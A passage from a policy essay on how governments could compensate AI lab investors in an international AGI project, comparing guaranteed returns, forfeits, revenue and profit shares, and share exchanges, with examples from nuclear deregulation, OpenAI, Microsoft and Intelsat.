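Chips also wear out or become obsolete much faster than power lines. If a lab buys $100 billion of chips and writes off their cost evenly over five years, its approved capital falls by $20 billion a year. A 10% return on that capital would fall from $10 billion in the first year to $2 billion in the fifth. A two-year halt in purchases would cut the lab's return by 40%, so it would have to keep buying chips to maintain its income. The contract would therefore reward the lab for expanding, even if the joint project was meant to be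 able to slow down.

Governments could avoid this by owning the computers, as the US government does at its nuclear weapons laboratories, but the lab would then have little capital to earn a return on. Britain's energy regulator instead adds a set share of a network company's total spending to its approved capital, whether the money goes on equipment or staff. Under that rule, a lab would earn as much from a dollar spent on safety research as from a dollar spent on chips, though it would still gain by spending more overall.

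Regulators can also refuse to count wasteful purchases. Aii, an infrastructure think tank, lists these "prudence reviews" among the protections for American electricity customers. Officials can judge whether a new power line is needed by looking at the demand for electricity. They would find it harder to judge whether a lab needed another $50 billion of computing, since the lab's own researchers may not know.

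### When nuclear plants lost their regulated returns

If guaranteed returns made companies safer, nuclear plants that lost them should have become more dangerous. Starting in the late 1990s, several American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and regulated companies sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent producers. The new owners had to sell electricity at market prices, with no regulator ensuring they recovered their costs. Some policymakers feared that these owners would neglect safety to save money.

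*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at those that stayed under regulation. Both groups experienced the same national trends, so the comparison helps separate the effect of the sales from general progress in the industry. The study also accounted for differences in the reactors' size and technology.

Safety improved at the reactors that were sold. Hausman (2014) reports fewer unplanned power changes caused by malfunctions, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions by the safety regulator and less radiation exposure for workers. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The plants also produced considerably more electricity after the sales, which one might expect to cause more accidents.

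Hausman's explanation is that a shutdown costs an owner far more if it sells power at market prices. A nuclear plant is cheap to run once built, so every day of operation was very profitable at those prices, and a safety problem that closed the plant for months was a financial disaster. A regulated company could recover most of its costs from customers anyway, so it had less reason to prevent shutdowns.

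Lei and Tsai (2019) questioned the size of the improvement in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*. When they re-examined the data on emergency shutdowns and corrected what they considered errors in the method, the effect became much smaller. It was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms. The sales may therefore have done little for safety, but neither study found that they made it worse. An earlier review of deregulated airlines and railways in the United States and nuclear power in Britain also found no widespread safety lapses, according to edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*.

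Hausman thinks the result depends on a strict safety regulator that can close a dangerous plant. Without one, the owner could keep running a faulty reactor and collect the profit. An AI lab would have a similar reason to prevent accidents if inspectors could shut down its models and it lost income for each day of the shutdown. If its investors were guaranteed a fixed return, they would lose no money during a shutdown.

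The study cannot show whether market ownership made a catastrophe more or less likely, because none happened. Hausman assumes that plants with fewer small failures are also less likely to have a very large one. That is reasonable for reactors, where a major accident often begins with a minor fault, but a dangerous AI model might perform well in everyday use. Hausman also warns that an owner who expects a plant to close soon may skip repairs. A lab near the end of its contract, or one that expected a training ban, could behave the same way.

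### Guarantees that end after a safety breach

Governments could give investors something to lose by agreeing to end the guarantee if the lab broke safety rules or caused a serious accident. A fixed return of $14 billion a year forever is worth $140 billion to investors who require a 10% return. In the release-or-test example, a year of tests reduces the chance of an accident by 8 percentage points. If an accident ended the payments, testing would save investors about $11 billion on average.

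This works like a forfeit, except that the governments would only have to stop paying, instead of collecting money from a company that might have none left. The threat would still be limited to the value of the remaining payments, so it would weaken as a temporary contract approached its end.

A guaranteed minimum can also reward testing if the governments attach the right conditions. Suppose they promise at least $92 billion to a lab that tests for a year and then has no accident. The lab's expected earnings from testing rise to just over $90 billion, slightly more than from releasing immediately. The governments would pay at most $7 billion to raise the lab's earnings from $85 billion to the guaranteed minimum, and they would reduce the expected public harm by $80 billion. They would need to define an adequate test beforehand, as with a forfeit for negligence.

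Investors would demand more money to cover the risk that the guarantee would end. If they saw a 5% chance of that each year, a promise of $14 billion a year would be worth about $89 billion to them instead of $140 billion. Governments would have to offer about $22 billion a year to bring the value back to $140 billion.

Governments would also be unlikely to carry out the threat. After an accident, the joint project would probably still need the lab's researchers and might have no other contractor. Pension funds that had bought the shares for their steady income would ask for help. If investors expected governments to give in, they would have little reason to insist on caution. Governments short of money might instead declare a minor error a breach so that they could stop paying.

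Smaller penalties would be easier to enforce. The 1918 railway law let the government deduct the cost of certain repairs and improvements from an owner's return if the owner should have paid for them. The owner could take a dispute to the referees and the court. These deductions settled accounts for upkeep and did not punish accidents, but a contract with a lab could use the same kind of deduction as a penalty, such as one year's return for a serious failure and ten years' for hiding it. A lab that reported a problem promptly might lose very little, so its managers would not be tempted to keep quiet.

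Investors would have to find both the payments and the penalties credible. MP Materials' guarantee depends on Congress providing money each year. *Unpacking the Department of Defense and MP Materials Critical Minerals Partnership* (Wu, 2025) calculates that the price guarantee alone could cost about $300 million a year, and notes that the fund likely to pay for it cannot hold more than $750 million. When it announced the deal, MP Materials (2025) warned investors that the money might not be available and that Congress, a court or the administration might find parts of the agreement unauthorised or void. A promise of $14 billion a year to an AI lab would be a much bigger target for budget cuts.

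Investors who doubted that promise would want their money sooner, but money already paid is hard to take back. Governments could instead give an independent trust enough at the start to fund ten years of payments. At 4.5% interest, paying investors $14 billion a year would take about $111 billion. The trustees would pay investors annually unless a safety inspectorate found a breach. If the forfeited money went to outside safety research, the governments would gain nothing by inventing a breach.

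## Sharing revenue, profit or ownership of the project

Governments would owe investors a guaranteed return even if the joint project earned nothing. Governments could instead give investors part of whatever the project earns. This could be a fixed percentage of its revenue, or of the profit left after costs. Investors could also receive shares in the project. Shareholders would have a claim on its profits for as long as it exists, and could usually sell their shares.

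### Who pays for safety work

Suppose the project sells $500 billion of AI services in a year and spends $400 billion, leaving a profit of $100 billion. The lab would receive $10 billion from either 2% of sales or 10% of profit. It would receive the same amount from owning 10% of the project's shares if the project paid out all its profit.

The project then spends another $20 billion on safety work that doesn't affect its sales, and its profit falls to $80 billion. A lab with the revenue share still receives $10 billion, so the governments bear the whole cost. A lab with the profit share or the ownership share receives $8 billion, so it bears $2 billion of the cost and the governments bear the other $18 billion.

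This assumes that the project pays for the safety work or reimburses the lab. A lab that had to fund the work itself would pay the full $20 billion under all three arrangements and lose $10 billion over the year.

| Lab's claim | Income before the safety work | Income if the project pays for it | Income if the lab pays for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of sales | $10 billion | $10 billion | −$10 billion |
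| 10% of profit | $10 billion | $8 billion | −$10 billion |
| 10% of the shares | $10 billion | $8 billion | −$10 billion |

Reimbursement therefore matters more here than the choice between revenue and profit. The governments could also leave the cost of approved safety work out when they calculate the lab's profit share, which would bring the payment back to $10 billion. But the lab would then gain by labelling ordinary costs as safety work. Relabelling $50 billion of them would raise its payment by $5 billion.

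Safety work can also delay sales, and a lab with a profit share has much more to lose from a delay than one with a revenue share. If tests hold back a model and the year's sales fall to $450 billion while costs stay at $400 billion, the revenue share drops from $10 billion to $9 billion, but the profit share drops to $5 billion.

A revenue share has a different fault. The lab earns money even on sales that lose money for the project. If the project spends $12 billion to win $10 billion of extra sales, a 2% revenue share brings the lab another $200 million, whereas a 10% profit share would cost it $200 million. A lab with a revenue share might therefore press the governments to offer a model more widely than they should.

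### The percentage that would replace the forgone return

The revenue share that replaces a given value is

percentage of sales = value to replace × (required return − growth of sales) ÷ first year's sales

If sales never grow, the $175 billion a year needed to replace Anthropic's $1.75 trillion valuation is 35% of $500 billion. The project in the example makes only $100 billion of profit, so the governments would lose $75 billion a year by paying that amount, and even a 100% profit share would be too small.

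The table repeats the calculation for larger sales and for a lab that would give up less value. The middle row uses the generous assumption that Anthropic keeps its cash and that sales of its existing products never fall. The last row uses the assumption that a ban on outside training has already cut the company's value by 90%, and that the company keeps nothing under the contract.

| Value to replace | Sales of $500 billion, level | Sales of $1 trillion, level | Sales of $1 trillion, growing 5% a year |
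|---|---|---|---|
| $1.75 trillion | 35% | 17.5% | 8.75% |
| $1.1 trillion | 22% | 11% | 5.5% |
| $175 billion | 3.5% | 1.75% | 0.9% |

Sales of $1 trillion are conceivable. Damodaran expects Anthropic alone to reach them by 2036, and a project whose members had banned its competitors might sell more. At the profit margin he assumes, the lab's $175 billion would be 64% of the project's profit. A revenue share could therefore replace what shareholders give up, which an ordinary contract fee cannot, but only if the governments ran the project as a very profitable business and gave most of the profit to the lab.

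The project would also need time to build its sales. If the payments began five years late, every percentage in the table would have to be about 1.6 times as large, so the 35% would become 56%.

### What happened to OpenAI's profit cap

Governments that gave away a large share of sales might want to limit the total paid out. OpenAI set such a limit in 2019, when it began to take money from private investors. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in and expected to set lower caps for later ones.

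OpenAI loosened the limits as it needed more capital. In 2023 it reportedly agreed to let them rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would multiply a cap by about six in a decade. In March 2025 it announced a $40 billion funding round that could shrink to $20 billion if the company had not restructured by the end of the year. The restructuring in October replaced the capped claims with ordinary shares.

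Sam Altman told staff in May 2025 that OpenAI's capped-profit structure had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many good AGI companies. By that reasoning, a cap would suit a joint project that had banned its competitors. But OpenAI also removed its caps because it wanted money from investors who disliked them. A tax-funded project could resist that pressure more easily than one that had to sell shares before each training run.

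A cap of 100 times the original investment would have no practical effect on Anthropic's shareholders today. The company has raised $259 billion, so the cap would allow them $25.9 trillion. A useful cap would have to be based on the lab's value when the contract began.

The design of the cap also affects how much the lab gains by hurrying. If investors receive a share of sales until they collect a fixed sum, a delay costs them because they get the same money later. If the unpaid balance grows at 10% a year, a delay costs them nothing, as long as they expect the project to pay in full eventually. They would then worry mainly about an accident that stopped the payments. But a balance of $1.75 trillion would grow by $175 billion in its first year, so the project would have to pay more than that to reduce it.

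### OpenAI's payments to Microsoft

OpenAI already pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, which is 20% according to a source who spoke to CNBC (Quartz, 2026). In April 2026 the two companies announced that these payments would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft stopped its own revenue-share payments to OpenAI.

The Information reported a $38 billion cap on Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, saving OpenAI an estimated $97 billion through 2030, according to Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*. These figures imply that without the cap OpenAI would have paid $135 billion, on sales of about $675 billion. The saving is about 11% of the $852 billion valuation of OpenAI given in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, though much of the saving would come years later.

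The payments no longer depend on whether OpenAI has achieved AGI (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). When they did, OpenAI stood to gain by announcing AGI early and Microsoft by disputing the announcement. If a joint project ended the lab's revenue share once the models reached a certain level of capability, the lab would have a similar reason to understate what they could do.

OpenAI removed the cap on its investors' profits in October 2025, and six months later it obtained a cap on Microsoft's revenue share. Both changes left more for new shareholders. At the time of the second change, Amazon was planning to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which was preparing to go public. In return for the cap, the payments to Microsoft no longer stop at AGI. Still, investors who accepted a thirty-year revenue share from a joint project should expect the governments to reopen the terms whenever they needed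 more money.

Microsoft also earns a great deal from OpenAI as a supplier. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue between July and September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year, so a 20% share of them would be only about $2.5 billion a quarter. Most of the rest was probably payment for computing. An investor that also rents computers to the project would earn money on long safety tests, so it might object to them less than other shareholders would.

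### How Intelsat paid its owners

Intelsat, the model for MacAskill's design, gave its members ownership of the satellite network. COMSAT's 1993 annual report compares each member to a partner in a business. Members supplied capital in proportion to their shares and paid for their use of the satellites. They divided the money left after operating expenses in the same proportion.

Each March, Intelsat adjusted members' shares to match their use of the network over the previous six months. It set its charges so that a member's capital would earn between 16% and 18% a year before tax when others used it. A country that supplied a fifth of the capital and carried a fifth of the traffic was therefore mostly paying itself.

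COMSAT, the American member, was Intelsat's largest owner, with 20.2% in March 1994. Its stake brought in $26 million in 1993 after COMSAT paid its own charges, a little under 8% of its share of Intelsat's $1.7 billion of equity. COMSAT also made money by reselling satellite capacity to American telephone companies and broadcasters.

A lab's investors would have to reject the yearly adjustment, because they would hardly use the project and their shares would shrink towards zero. But they would want something like Intelsat's rule on charges, because the governments that own a joint project would also be among its customers.

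Suppose the governments cut prices, and sales fall from $500 billion to $420 billion while costs stay at $400 billion. The customers, many of them in the member countries, save $80 billion. The project's profit falls to $20 billion, and investors with 10% of the shares receive $2 billion instead of $10 billion. Investors with 2% of sales would still receive $8.4 billion. A lab's investors would therefore be safer with a share of revenue, unless they had a vote or there were a rule on prices.

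Intelsat gave its members benefits besides money, including free access to its inventions and technical data, according to Forethought's history of the organisation. Members' companies could also win contracts in proportion to their country's investment, if their price and quality were competitive. An AI company might value access to a joint project's inventions and data more than dividends, but the project could hardly give its training methods to every shareholder and still control who built dangerous models.

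The treaty could also make the shares more valuable by exempting the project from tax. GAO's *Tax Policy* (2004), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, explains that Intelsat paid no American income tax, while COMSAT paid tax on its income from Intelsat. A lab that held project shares would probably also pay tax on its income from the project.

### Exchanging lab shares for project shares

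MacAskill's proposal for Forethought reserves 52% of the project's equity for the United States and 15% for the other founding members. Countries that obey the rules without joining would share another 10%. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, and use the money for successive training runs. Only countries could vote. MacAskill hopes that letting companies buy in would make the plan more acceptable to the private sector.

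The right to buy shares in the project compensates investors only if they can buy the shares for less than they are worth, because a person who pays $100 for a share worth $100 is no richer. Suppose the project raises $1 trillion and lab investors buy the whole 23% for $230 billion. If the project is later worth $3 trillion, their stake is worth $690 billion and they gain $460 billion, about a quarter of Anthropic's valuation. If the project instead earns a steady $100 billion a year and investors require a 10% return, it is worth $1 trillion and they gain nothing.

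The governments could accept shares in the lab as payment instead of cash. MacAskill gives no terms for such an exchange, and the two sides would have to agree on what the lab was worth. If both sides' contributions counted equally,

investors' part of the project = agreed value of the lab ÷ (agreed value of the lab + governments' investment)

| How the two sides value Anthropic | Agreed value | Investors' part if governments put in $1 trillion |
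|---|---|---|
| Market value | $1.75 trillion | 64% |
| Money the company has raised | $259 billion | 21% |
| Value after a ban cuts it by 90% | $175 billion | 15% |

At market value, Anthropic's shareholders would own more of the project than all its member governments together. The governments could deny them votes, but would still have to give them 64% of the profit. Only the two lower valuations would keep their stake within MacAskill's 23%, and shareholders would accept those valuations only if they expected the project to be extremely profitable or thought the ban was certain. For 23% of the project to be worth $1.75 trillion, the whole project would have to be worth $7.6 trillion and earn about $760 billion a year. Including OpenAI at $1.25 trillion would raise the necessary value to $13 trillion and leave no shares to sell for cash.

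Investors without votes would want protection in the contract. They would probably ask for a public market in the shares, a rule on prices, and the right to buy enough of each new issue to keep their percentage. They might also want payment if the governments decided to give a model away. Each of these terms would limit what the governments could do with the project, and some might discourage them from holding back a profitable but dangerous model.

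As with a buyout, the governments could discourage a race for the contract by making the same offer to the owners of every leading lab. These owners would then all own part of the project, whichever lab did the work. Researchers at the losing labs would also have less reason to oppose the project, and might join it.

### Bostrom's case for leaving the labs in private hands

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) would avoid the problem of compensation by leaving AGI development in companies that people all over the world can invest in. Governments would regulate the companies and could stop them from releasing unsafe products, but would promise not to seize them or impose punitive taxes. Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one such company or several.

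As for the participation condition, the lab's investors would keep their whole business, and governments would owe them nothing. Bostrom thinks AI companies may find contract work for an international project less attractive than running their own programmes. He also points out that private investors and existing public funds, such as pension funds, could supply the money. Many governments would struggle to pay their share of a project large enough to dominate the field.

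He also sees wide ownership as protection. Politicians and wealthy people who owned shares would have reason to oppose a seizure, and foreign governments could invest in the leading company instead of racing against it. The law on company shares already exists, whereas a treaty could take years. Anthropic's flotation has since brought this model closer by letting the public buy its shares.

Bostrom concedes that some countries might prefer an organisation like Intelsat. It could seem more legitimate than a foreign company, and its profits might escape American tax.

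Critics object that the proposal would make founders and early investors immensely rich, and some think those people have endangered everyone by building the technology. Governments could tax the gains, but not so heavily that investors would consider the tax a seizure. Other critics doubt that foreign governments would trust an American promise to respect their shares. The US government's temporary order barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models gives this doubt some support, though the order did not affect anyone's shares.

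A more serious objection is that this ownership model might fail if making AI safe required a long pause. Companies owned by investors have to consider returns, and several of them would be competing. Bostrom answers that either the company or the government could stop a dangerous release, and that governments could restrict development to one company if competition was the danger. But the shareholders who are supposed to defend the company against seizure would also have reason to fight a pause. A one-year delay to Anthropic's growth would cost its owners about $160 billion, and under this model those owners would include powerful people in many countries.

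MacAskill's project would leave fewer private shareholders with a reason to resist, but its member governments would share the profits. The choice between the two models depends partly on whether governments would give up revenue more readily than investors would, and on whether voters would accept paying for the project.

### Paying investors without rewarding haste

Any arrangement that gives the lab a share of sales or profit rewards it for releasing models early and to many customers. In the release-or-test example, a lab with a tenth of revenue gained only $0.67 billion by skipping a year of tests. Investors may demand a much larger share. With 35% of revenue, the lab would gain $2.3 billion by skipping them, and it would take a forfeit of about $29 billion to make it choose to test.

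The governments would receive the other 65%, so they would gain $4.4 billion in expected revenue from the early release. But testing reduces expected public harm by $80 billion. Even if the member countries suffered only a tenth of that harm, testing would save them $8 billion, so they should still choose to test. They might skip testing if their finance ministries had already budgeted for the revenue and thought an accident unlikely.

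Intelsat's owners had a similar conflict of interest. They financed Intelsat and had a financial interest in its operations, according to a GAO report. A companion GAO report, *Competition in International Satellite Communications*, found that many of them were also the regulators who decided which rival satellite systems could enter their countries' markets. In a joint project, member governments would ban their competitors and also judge the safety of their own product.

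One remedy is to pay the lab from sales in later years. Suppose its tenth of revenue comes from a fixed period starting long after release, when sales will be $100 billion whether or not the lab has spent a year on tests. Testing is then worth $9.8 billion to the lab and releasing immediately is worth $9 billion, because an accident would destroy the later sales. The lab would choose to test even without a forfeit.

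Late payment, however, would increase the share that governments have to offer. At a required return of 10%, $10 billion received ten years late is worth only $3.9 billion today, so the share would have to be about 2.6 times as large. A lab that would otherwise need 3.5% of sales after a ban would need about 9%, which the project could probably afford, but a lab that would otherwise need 35% would need 91%.

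The governments could instead hold the money in a trust and add interest, so that investors lost less by waiting. The delay alone would not make the lab careful, since it would still earn more by releasing early. The lab would also have to lose the money if there was an accident. British regulators similarly require banks to hold back part of senior bankers' bonuses for several years, and the banks can cancel what they have not yet paid.

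If a lab receives a tenth of revenue, the forfeit has to exceed $8.4 billion. A trust that already held $10 billion from earlier models would be enough, and the governments could collect it even if the accident left the lab with nothing. But the trust would be empty when the lab released its first model for the project, so the governments could fund it at the start with part of the payment they owed investors for signing the contract.

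They could also pay the lab a share only on models that outside inspectors had approved. The lab would then earn nothing from an unapproved release, but it would gain a lot from faster approval. With a 2% share of $500 billion in annual sales, it would earn about $27 million more for each day sooner that approval came. That would give it good reason to flatter the inspectors, hire them away or complain about them to ministers.

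The governments could reduce that pressure by paying the lab while the inspectors held a model back. Paying the full $27 million a day would cover what the lab lost by cooperating, but would leave it no financial reason to fix the problem. At half that rate, the lab would still want approval but would have less reason to press the inspectors for it than if it were paid nothing. The inspectors would need the power to end the payments if the lab was wasting time.

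Under MacAskill's plan, the governments would decide when to release a model, by the same majorities that choose the lab. Countries with more equity would have more votes, so those that stood to gain most from sales would have the most influence over release.

The treaty could require a separate panel to approve any model before its release. Its members would earn a salary and own no shares in the project, the labs or their suppliers. The panel could refuse a release but not order one, so the governments could still withhold a model it had approved.

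People with no share of the revenue might be too cautious, because they would lose nothing while a useful model went unreleased. In the release-or-test example, a second year of tests made society $4 billion worse off. The treaty could reduce this risk by requiring the panel to publish its reasons and review each refusal every few months.

The panel would also depend on the lab for most of its information. If the researchers who tested the models received a share of sales, they could gain by leaving out a worrying result. The governments could pay those researchers only a salary and have another organisation repeat the most important tests.
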